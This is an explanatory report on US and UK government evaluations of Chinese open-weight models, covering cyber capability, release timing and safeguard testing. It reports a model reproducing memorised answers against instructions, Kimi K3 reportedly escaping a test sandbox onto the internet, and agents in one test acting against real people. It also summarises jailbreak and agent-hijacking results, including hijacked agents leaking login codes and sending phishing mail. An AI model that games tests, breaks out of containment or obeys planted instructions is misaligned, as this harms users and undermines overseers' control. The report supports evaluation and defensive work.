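| SMT 2025 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 92 | 94 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. FrontierScience combines olympiad problems with research-style questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Almost every model scored above 90% on the three mathematics tests, so those tests do little to show which is stronger. On the hacking tests and PortBench, the best closed models solved about 1.5 to nearly 3 times as much as GLM-5.2. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but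 it did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench, where each score has a margin of about five points.

### From download to score

CAISI described its procedure most fully in the two 2026 assessments. After downloading the weights, it chooses a numerical precision. The 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 suits a test of what people use, but an evaluator measuring the model's maximum ability might prefer the 16-bit original, since compression can reduce accuracy.

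The staff then load the model onto rented processors. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on three types of Nvidia data-centre chip, the H200, B200 and B300. It used the settings Z.ai recommends, including those for how much text the model can take in at once, how long its answers can be, and how random its word choices are. CAISI also followed the developers' advice on the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any task), kept the model's earlier reasoning available between steps, and set its "thinking" to the maximum.

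CAISI then reproduces some of the developer's published scores to rule out set-up errors. For GLM-5.2 it used GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, and the matching scores also indicated that 8-bit storage had not significantly harmed performance. For V4 Pro it repeated only GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. That check could miss a fault in how the model calls software tools, and such a fault could lower its results in hacking and programming, where CAISI found the widest gaps.

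To do tasks that take many steps, a model needs an agent, a program that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. CAISI ran every model with the ReAct agent in Inspect, AISI's testing software. With this agent, the model repeatedly reasons about what to do, calls a tool and reads the output. With a common agent, differences in scores are more likely to come from the models than from the software. But it could put a model at a disadvantage if the developer trained that model to work with a different agent. CAISI noted that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, agent and token limits.

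A token is a word or part of a word, and a token limit restricts how long a model can work on a task. CAISI counts "weighted" tokens, the sum of all the tokens the model writes, 23% of the distinct tokens it reads, and 2% of the total tokens it reads, including repeats. Repeats add up because an agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million distinct tokens, but repeats bring the total it reads to 20 million, its weighted use is 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000, or 830,000 tokens. That would fit within the 1 million CAISI allowed per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, but not the 500,000 it allowed on SWE-Bench Verified. On ExploitBench, CAISI instead limited each model to 300 messages.

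### Putting every model on one scale

Scores on nine benchmarks do not add up to a single ranking, so CAISI adapts a method from educational testing called item response theory. Examiners use it to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time, from a record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treats the AI models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

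p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, its probability of success p is one half, and p rises towards 1 as ability exceeds difficulty. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by 10. In May it described 200 points as tripling the odds, which is the same scale rounded. CAISI put V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260, each within 28 points either way. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%.

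The same 460-point gap produces a larger or smaller difference in success rates depending on how hard the tasks are. Where V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. Where V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99%, a difference too small for a short test to detect. On an exam with equal numbers of these two kinds of task and tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, V4 Pro would score 50% and GPT-5.5 about 85%. Two models can therefore score nearly the same on an easy benchmark and far apart on a hard one without any change in their abilities.

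CAISI fitted the statistical model to results from 35 AI systems to estimate all the values at once. The July calculation used the nine benchmarks in the table and six older ones that earlier models had taken. Because the systems have tasks in common, the method can also estimate missing results. V4 Pro attempted only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges, and CAISI estimated its 32% score from those. In May, CAISI gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain, so that a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would not outweigh one with thirty.

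CAISI chose the simplest version of the theory, which gives each model one ability score and each task one difficulty score, and said it predicts results well. That version assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models. It cannot represent a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, as the Chinese open-weight models roughly have been. The overall score therefore depends heavily on which domains CAISI includes. In July, CAISI partly addressed this by fitting a separate statistical model to the cyber benchmarks alone.

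CAISI converts ability points into months by plotting each model's score against its release date and drawing a trend line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from the same country. V4 Pro's nearest American match was GPT-5, which puts it eight months behind. This figure does not measure the lead in points. Opus 4.6, which was about two months older than V4 Pro, scored 999, which was 199 points more than V4 Pro. GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as V4 Pro, scored another 261 points higher. More than half of the American lead in points had therefore appeared in about two months, but V4 Pro would have been eight months behind even without GPT-5.5, because it would still have matched GPT-5.

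### DeepSeek's two months and CAISI's eight

DeepSeek's technical report puts V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implies that it was about two months behind American models when CAISI tested it. CAISI's estimate of the lag is four times as long. The two used different tests, and DeepSeek chose which ones to report. CAISI said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. V4 Pro trailed American models most on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report.

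One possible explanation is that V4 Pro saw public test questions, or similar material, during training. This would fit its scores, which came within 5 points of Opus 4.6's on the public SWE-Bench Verified but differed by 16 points on the held-out PortBench. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as V4 Pro, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, so PortBench may simply be harder in a way that separates the strongest models from the rest. CTF-Archive-Diamond is also public, so CAISI's use of held-out tests cannot explain the whole difference between its results and DeepSeek's.

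Tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 show why evaluators want questions that no model has seen. Irregular, a security company, tested whether the model could find flaws that testers had deliberately inserted into open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some runs it gave the model an early hint, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. The model reproduced memorised code even when Irregular forbade it. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, and warned that cutting off internet access does not remove what a model has memorised.

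Comparisons in percentages can make the gap look smaller still. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3% behind the American leader on LiveBench, a public set of tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. By late November, the leading Chinese model scored 47 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives those figures and adds that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that set Chinese models back slightly. The two comparisons use different models, dates and tests, and a percentage lead on one test cannot be converted into a lead on another. Months are easier to compare across tests, although estimates in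 months also vary. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate of three to six months in September and suggests that the gap could now grow to nine, partly because of tighter American chip controls.

### Why AISI found a gap of four to seven months

AISI used two kinds of cyber test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form), cryptography and attacks on websites. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

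The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry an attack from first entry to final objective. AISI's main range, called The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stopped making progress. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model in cyber even when it was new.

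| Model | CAISI, all domains | CAISI, cyber | AISI, short cyber tasks | AISI, cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months (GPT-5) | – | 5 months (Opus 4.5) | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| GLM-5.2 | About 6 months (GPT-5.2) | About 4 months (Opus 4.6) | 4 months (Opus 4.6) | Just under 7 months (Opus 4.5) |

CAISI's estimate of eight months and AISI's of four to seven do not conflict, because CAISI's covers V4 Pro in five domains, while AISI's is based only on the cyber results of GLM-5.2, which came out about two months later. Both institutes matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to Opus 4.6 using mostly different tasks, and their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

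The choice of domains affects the overall gap because open models are weaker in some than in others. In May, abstract reasoning counted for a fifth of CAISI's overall figure, and V4 Pro, then the leading Chinese model, scored 46% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles against 79% for GPT-5.5. CAISI did not use ARC-AGI-2 for GLM-5.2 in July. Leaving out this weak domain may explain part of the fall in the overall gap from eight months to six, so the two figures do not prove that China was catching up. AISI has firmer evidence of a narrowing gap in cyber. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

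GLM-5.2 was further behind on the ranges than on the short tasks, which suggests that open models have more trouble sustaining a long attack than carrying out its parts. AISI is cautious about this because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also cannot tell from a model's progress whether the model stalled because it lacked the skill for one step or because it lost track of its plan. The ranges have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they show what a model might do to a poorly protected network.

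### Later assessments

CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary test of Kimi K3 in July. On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. The five work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and has an interest in how the public sees open ones. In their own tests, GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks without human help, an ability they had first seen in Mythos Preview five months earlier. In the summer, AISI had warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but GLM-5.3 appears to have repeated at least part of it.

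Two groups outside government have reported similar results. The company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many cyber benchmarks into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored at the level the best closed models had reached on that index six to seven months earlier. This gap is wider than the four months CAISI and AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks, but Epoch's index covers different tests, so the difference does not show that the gap has grown.

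On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as the previous model, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Japan is not publicly known to have tested a closed frontier model before release. Because Z.ai had published the weights, the institute did not need an access agreement to study one of the most capable hacking models available.

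### Disputes over method

Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench because CAISI keeps its tasks private, so only CAISI could notice if the tasks contain errors or happen to suit American models. CAISI says secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data, and in May it said it planned to publish a detailed description. Outsiders also have to trust CAISI's statement that it chose the benchmarks in advance. However, most of the suite is public, and CAISI has disclosed its agent program, settings and token limits, so another laboratory could download GLM-5.2 and repeat eight of the nine capability tests.

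Repeating these tests might not give exactly the same numbers. In July CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark, with no explanation for the change. The difference is small compared with GPT-5.5's lead but larger than the margin, so the published margins probably do not include everything that can vary between runs.

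CAISI's cost comparisons depend even more on which American model it chooses. In September 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026 the comparison favoured DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI said it chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model left after excluding those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token.

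That rule is reasonable for a customer choosing between models of similar price and quality, but it excludes the expensive American models from the comparison. AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, the closed model it matched on short cyber tasks, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI and AISI both counted only tasks that both models had solved, so neither figure includes money spent on failures. Chinese models can therefore look somewhat or dramatically cheaper, depending on the American model chosen for comparison.

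AISI acknowledged that it made no special effort to elicit better performance from the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated their maximum ability slightly. A determined attacker might write a better agent program for GLM-5.2 or train it further on hacking, and neither institute reported trying this in these tests. To check whether its token limit had held the models back, AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks. Each open model still matched the same closed ones, so the limit probably did not distort the gap. The check did not measure gains from a better agent program or further training.

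Trained refusals could also lower a capability score, since CAISI left them in place, but they seem to have made little difference. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, and AISI got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals by retrying. A future model with stronger refusals would be harder to measure this way, and evaluators would have to decide whether to remove them.

### The closed half of every comparison

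An evaluator can measure the capability gap between open and closed models only if it has scores for both, and it needs the closed developers' help to get the best scores from their models. For the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI had unfiltered versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If it had used only the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it would have counted any hacking task that a filter blocked as a failure, and GLM-5.2 would have looked closer to the frontier than it was.

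Losing access to a single model can have the same effect. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5, the next best, scored 40.7%. If Anthropic had refused to provide Mythos Preview, CAISI would have compared GLM-5.2's 21.4% with GPT-5.5's score and found that the best closed model scored about twice as high, instead of nearly three times. The gap in months might not have changed, since GLM-5.2 matched the older Opus 4.6, but CAISI would have missed how large the latest jump was.

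Anyone with enough computing power can check CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2, but checking its figures for the unfiltered closed models requires the developers' permission.

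## How soon governments can test, and the case of Kimi K3

Government evaluators can run an open-weight model on their own servers only after the developer publishes the weights. AISI wants defenders to prepare before an open model reaches a given level of hacking ability, and that time ends the day such a model can be downloaded. Defenders who read a government assessment a month later learn of the model's ability after their time to prepare has ended.

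### From release to first assessment

The table shows how long it took CAISI or AISI to publish a first assessment of six Chinese models.

| Model | Release | First assessment by CAISI or AISI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | About 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | December 2025 | 4 to 8 weeks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 days at most |
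| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026, as a service only | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026, with weights due two weeks later | 17 September 2026 | 34 days |

The eight months for R1 had more to do with politics than with testing. CAISI took its current form only in June 2025 and received its instruction to evaluate Chinese models a month later, in the AI Action Plan. It has been much faster since. CAISI says it tested Kimi K2 Thinking in the month the model came out, and it published the results the next month.

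The GLM-5.2 row uses 17 July, the date NIST (2026) gives for the release of CAISI's report, although the cover is dated 8 July. The report values Z.ai at $65 billion as of 17 July, so staff were still editing it nine days after the cover date. CAISI had probably finished its tests by 8 July, 22 days after the model came out, and the public waited another nine days for the results.

The weights of the first four models were public from the start, so no developer could have delayed CAISI. CAISI seems to need about a month for a full assessment with its current staff and computers. CAISI and AISI reported on Kimi K3 within a week by running far fewer tests.

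### The first week of Kimi K3

Moonshot opened K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The model drew attention because it scored close to leading American models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of K3's hacking ability on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

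CAISI had run GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its own servers but could not yet do the same with K3. UK AISI and CAISI said they ran only selected tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They did not describe the setup or name the company that ran the servers.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
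| ExploitBench, tasks where the model could run any code it chose | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports the American average on ExploitBench and notes that the institutes did not name the models. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to reading and changing its memory and finally running arbitrary code, which lets the attacker take over the target. K3 earned all its credit at the earlier stages.

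K3 completed the whole attack once on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Four closed models had already done the same. K3's trained refusals did not stop it from attempting any of this, so they probably did not lower its scores.

Chance could have greatly affected the results of both tests. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap, so the number of completed attacks is weak evidence of how far K3 trails the best models. The average step reached is better evidence because it uses the progress made in every attempt.

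K3's overall cyber score is even less certain. The institutes calculated it with the same statistical method as CAISI's earlier assessments, but they had results from only the 41 ExploitBench tasks for K3, while the other models had taken several benchmarks, so they gave K3 a wider margin of error. That margin accounts for the small number of tasks but not for untested skills, and all 41 tasks are about the V8 engine. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 22 points on the capture-the-flag challenges, but CAISI would have rated the two about equal if it had used only ExploitBench, where they were less than three points apart.

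The American comparison group had also become stronger. Its average on ExploitBench was 19 points above the best American score in the GLM-5.2 assessment. Newer models probably account for most of that increase, since GLM-5.2's own score changed little between the two reports. K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the American group. The institutes did not estimate its gap in months.

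### The August update and the missing follow-up

NIST updated the K3 assessment on 12 August without explaining what had changed. The main results appear unchanged. Shen reported 32.2% for K3 on 24 July, which matches the current 32%, and TechInformed gave the same cyber range figures for the American models before the update. On the revised page, the weights are still listed as due by 27 July and K3's overall score still comes from one benchmark, so CAISI and AISI did not use the update to add tests of the downloaded model.

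By then they could have run such tests, because Moonshot had released the weights, a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model. AISI's postponed test of K3 would have covered the 70 short tasks as well as the cyber ranges. But AISI's list of publications up to 26 October contains no such test, and CAISI's next known assessment covered GLM-5.3.

AISI may have tested K3 and kept the results private. It was also changing the security of its test environment that autumn, after AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. K3 itself had got onto the internet from a closed environment during cyber tests in Britain, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after K3 came out, so an institute with limited staff had a good reason to move on to the newer model.

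Private evaluators did test the downloaded model. Irregular ran K3 on its own servers and reported the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of these challenges by the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve them in early 2026. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages without finishing a challenge. On FrontierCyber, which asks models to find unknown weaknesses in real software, K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

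Irregular thought the gap with the closed models might be shrinking on some long tasks, while AISI and CAISI emphasised how large it was. Their results are consistent, because in both sets of tests K3 sometimes finished a long attack that GLM-5.2 could not, and closed models did so more reliably.

Tests on a developer's service can also differ from tests on downloaded weights. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's service, with reasoning and a filter on, and from the official weights on another company's servers, with both off. Because reasoning, filter and host all changed together, the audit cannot show which of them caused a difference in K3's behaviour. An evaluator with the weights can change one at a time, but AISI and CAISI did not have that option in July.

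### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the data Moonshot says it removed

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and tried to limit the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. It said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the reinforcement learning environments, where a model learns by trial and reward. It kept general programming skills. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures.

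Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, as promised, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anyone with enough computing power can now check some of its claims.

| Moonshot's claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro is better than K3 at attacking software | The weights of both models, which are public |
| K3.1 Pro scores 81.0% on the internal benchmark | The weights and Moonshot's private test tasks |
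| A version without the measures scores 90.5% | The private tasks and the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has not released |
| Moonshot removed cyber-related training data | The training data |

Outsiders can therefore measure how capable K3.1 Pro is, but not how much capability the filtering removed. They would need the unfiltered version, which only Moonshot can provide. On this question, state evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill as much as they do with a closed model.

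The filtering may also have done less than Moonshot's two figures, 81.0% and 90.5%, suggest. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces the company's table of results, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the internal benchmark and GLM-5.3 scored 57.1%. These four percentages match 17, 19, 18 and 12 correct answers out of 21, so the benchmark probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, K3.1 Pro solved 17 with filtering and 19 without, a difference that could easily be chance. That difference also moved it from one task ahead of DeepSeek's model to one behind.

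Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on a huge body of text. Removing cyber data from post-training therefore could not remove what K3 already knew, which may help explain why K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor on Moonshot's own cyber test.

Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on the public ExploitBench, more than twice the 32% that AISI and CAISI measured for K3 in July and close to the average of the leading American models at that time. Moonshot may have used a different agent program or more generous limits, so the real improvement could be smaller. It also reported higher scores for newer closed models, including 91.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. But if 74.7% is roughly right, an open-weight model that its developer had deliberately weakened reached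 the level of July's leading closed models on this benchmark in about three months.

People who download K3.1 Pro could also train it on hacking material to try to restore what Moonshot left out. After testing open-weight protein models, AISI reported on 26 October that filtering their training data was an effective safeguard, but that its effect would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. This may not hold for language models and hacking, but state evaluators could use K3.1 Pro's weights to find out.

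The outside evidence known so far on K3.1 Pro is about its usefulness. Arena, which ranks models by users' experience, placed it first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall after more than 17,500 long working sessions. No government test of its hacking ability is publicly known.

### After the weights are out

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer delay the release or withdraw the model if a test shows that the model is dangerous. The European Commission has the power to recall a model from the market, but a recall would not reach the copies that other people hold.

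Moonshot and Z.ai have recently announced models days or weeks before publishing their weights. Moonshot planned a gap of up to 11 days for K3 and left 12 days for K3.1 Pro. Z.ai planned two weeks for GLM-5.3 to allow for safety evaluation, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). A bad test result during the gap could still persuade a developer to keep the weights private. But outside evaluators can use the model only through a service, as with a closed model, and the developer decides how long the gap lasts and whether to act on a warning. The K3 assessment is the only known government test published during such a gap. It showed K3 well behind the American models, which gave Moonshot little reason to withhold the weights.

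Testing a model after release can still help security teams decide which weaknesses to fix first, hosting companies add filters to their services, and government agencies decide whether to allow the model on their systems. The findings may also affect the developer's next model. About a week after China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to advance the overall frontier of hacking ability. The timing suggests that government pressure played a part, but Moonshot may have had other reasons.

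### The proposal for assessments within 72 hours

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to work much faster. Its report *Red Lines* recommends that the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, publish a national security risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The assessments would look for vulnerability to attacks such as jailbreaks and agent hijacking. The report also calls for alerts from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and a new centre where organisations could share information about AI threats. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) contains a Chinese translation of the report, with an introduction that treats it as hawkish advocacy.

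Governments have good reason to test quickly. CNAS reports that within weeks of R1's release, more than 20 of China's large state-owned industrial companies had begun building it into their operations. Companies elsewhere also have reason to adopt Chinese models quickly, because CNAS found them priced up to 17 times lower than American ones. Even a month-long assessment may reach buyers after they have chosen a model, and CAISI's assessment of R1 took eight months.

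Three days is probably enough to test for the weaknesses that CNAS names. Trying every combination of the 30 requests and 30 jailbreaks in CAISI's GLM-5.2 test takes only 900 prompts, and software can grade the answers. The results would help a company that plans to use the model in its own products. They would be much less useful for judging the risk from criminals, who can remove a downloaded model's refusals.

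What criminals could do with the model depends on its capabilities, which take longer to measure. AISI and CAISI needed seven days to produce results from one benchmark and one cyber range for K3. An evaluator in a hurry might also skip the checks that catch set-up errors, and in a cyber test such an error could make a dangerous model look harmless.

Huxiu's translation does not specify whether the 72 hours would start when a developer opens its service or publishes the weights. If they started with the service, the deadline for K3 would have been 19 July, eight days before the weights were due. That would have left time for a warning, but evaluators would have had to rely on Moonshot's service. If the 72 hours started with the weights, CAISI could run the model on its own servers, but a warning would come too late to stop the release.

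A better rule might require a short preliminary report within days and a full assessment by a fixed later date. K3 got a preliminary report in a week, but the full test that AISI announced had still not appeared three months later. A 72-hour deadline alone would not make an institute publish a full assessment.

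## Government tests of safeguards, security and political bias

CAISI tests open-weight models for weaknesses as well as abilities. It reported how easily outsiders could misuse DeepSeek's models or turn them against their users in September 2025, and did the same for GLM-5.2 in July 2026. Two of its 2025 assessments also measured how often Chinese models repeated the Chinese government's positions. As in its capability tests, CAISI ran the downloaded weights without adding or removing anything.

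### Hijacked agents

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) reports that CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework for measuring how well agents resist planted instructions, in its 2025 tests of agent hijacking. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed malicious instructions 12 times as often on average as agents built on American frontier models. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

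News reports on the full assessment give rates for particular attacks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts in one set of tests, while the leading American model produced none. These rates are more useful than the multiple of 12, which depends on how low the American rate is. If the American models had leaked the login codes in 2% of tests, the multiple for that attack would have doubled, even though R1 would have been no easier to hijack.

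CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 with HijackEval, a private test it had built. The attacker has four possible goals and three places to hide instructions, which makes 12 combinations. For each combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on a set of practice scenarios, picked the one that worked best against the model, and measured its success on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

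CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This evidence is weaker because CAISI ran the search only five times, with one goal and one hiding place. The 2025 and 2026 results also come from different tests, so they cannot be used to measure how much Chinese models improved in between. GLM-5.2 is better compared with the other Chinese models CAISI tested alongside it, including Kimi K2.6 and a version of DeepSeek V4, and it seemed harder to hijack than they were.

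Blocking every known attack is weak evidence that a model is secure. NIST reported that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when testers wrote new attacks specifically for it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a larger trial, a public contest hosted by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. Some models were much easier to hijack than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on less robust ones too, but not the other way around. GLM-5.2 would probably not have kept its perfect score in a contest like this.

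### Requests for harmful help

When CAISI put openly malicious requests to R1-0528 using a common jailbreak, the model responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models, based on detailed answers to requests about phishing, malware and other forbidden subjects.

CAISI's summary does not give a separate figure for gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the assessment. It would be the fairest model to compare with DeepSeek, because people who download either one get no filters from its developer. Hartford claims in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak, but he offers no measurements and makes uncensored models himself. If he is right, part of the gap between DeepSeek and the American models comes from the difference between open and closed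 models.

The three-part GLM-5.2 assessment compared the model with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, all with their public safeguards on, and with the other Chinese open-weight models.

| What CAISI asked for | Size of the test | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Help with hacking, for a stated malicious purpose | 30 requests, asked plainly and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most requests, even with a jailbreak |
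| A working attack on a known software flaw, with no malicious purpose stated | 10 ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 messages each | Refused none |
| Answers to sensitive biology questions | A private set of selected questions, with and without jailbreaks | Answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese ones |

The first two results suggest that GLM-5.2's refusals depend heavily on how the user describes the task. Security staff also write attacks to test their own systems, so a developer that trained its model to refuse all such work would lose legitimate customers. But a criminal can leave out their purpose. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks.

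The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker who got the model to comply did not always get anything useful. For biology, CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed answer that would fail in a laboratory counted the same as one that would work. The biology results therefore show how willing GLM-5.2 was to answer, but not how dangerous its answers were.

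The tests were small, so a model that refused all 30 hacking requests could still comply with up to about 10% of such requests in general. A model that refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks could still refuse as many as a quarter of such tasks. But Z.ai published no results of its own on hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's tests filled a gap.

### Why prompting gives only a lower bound

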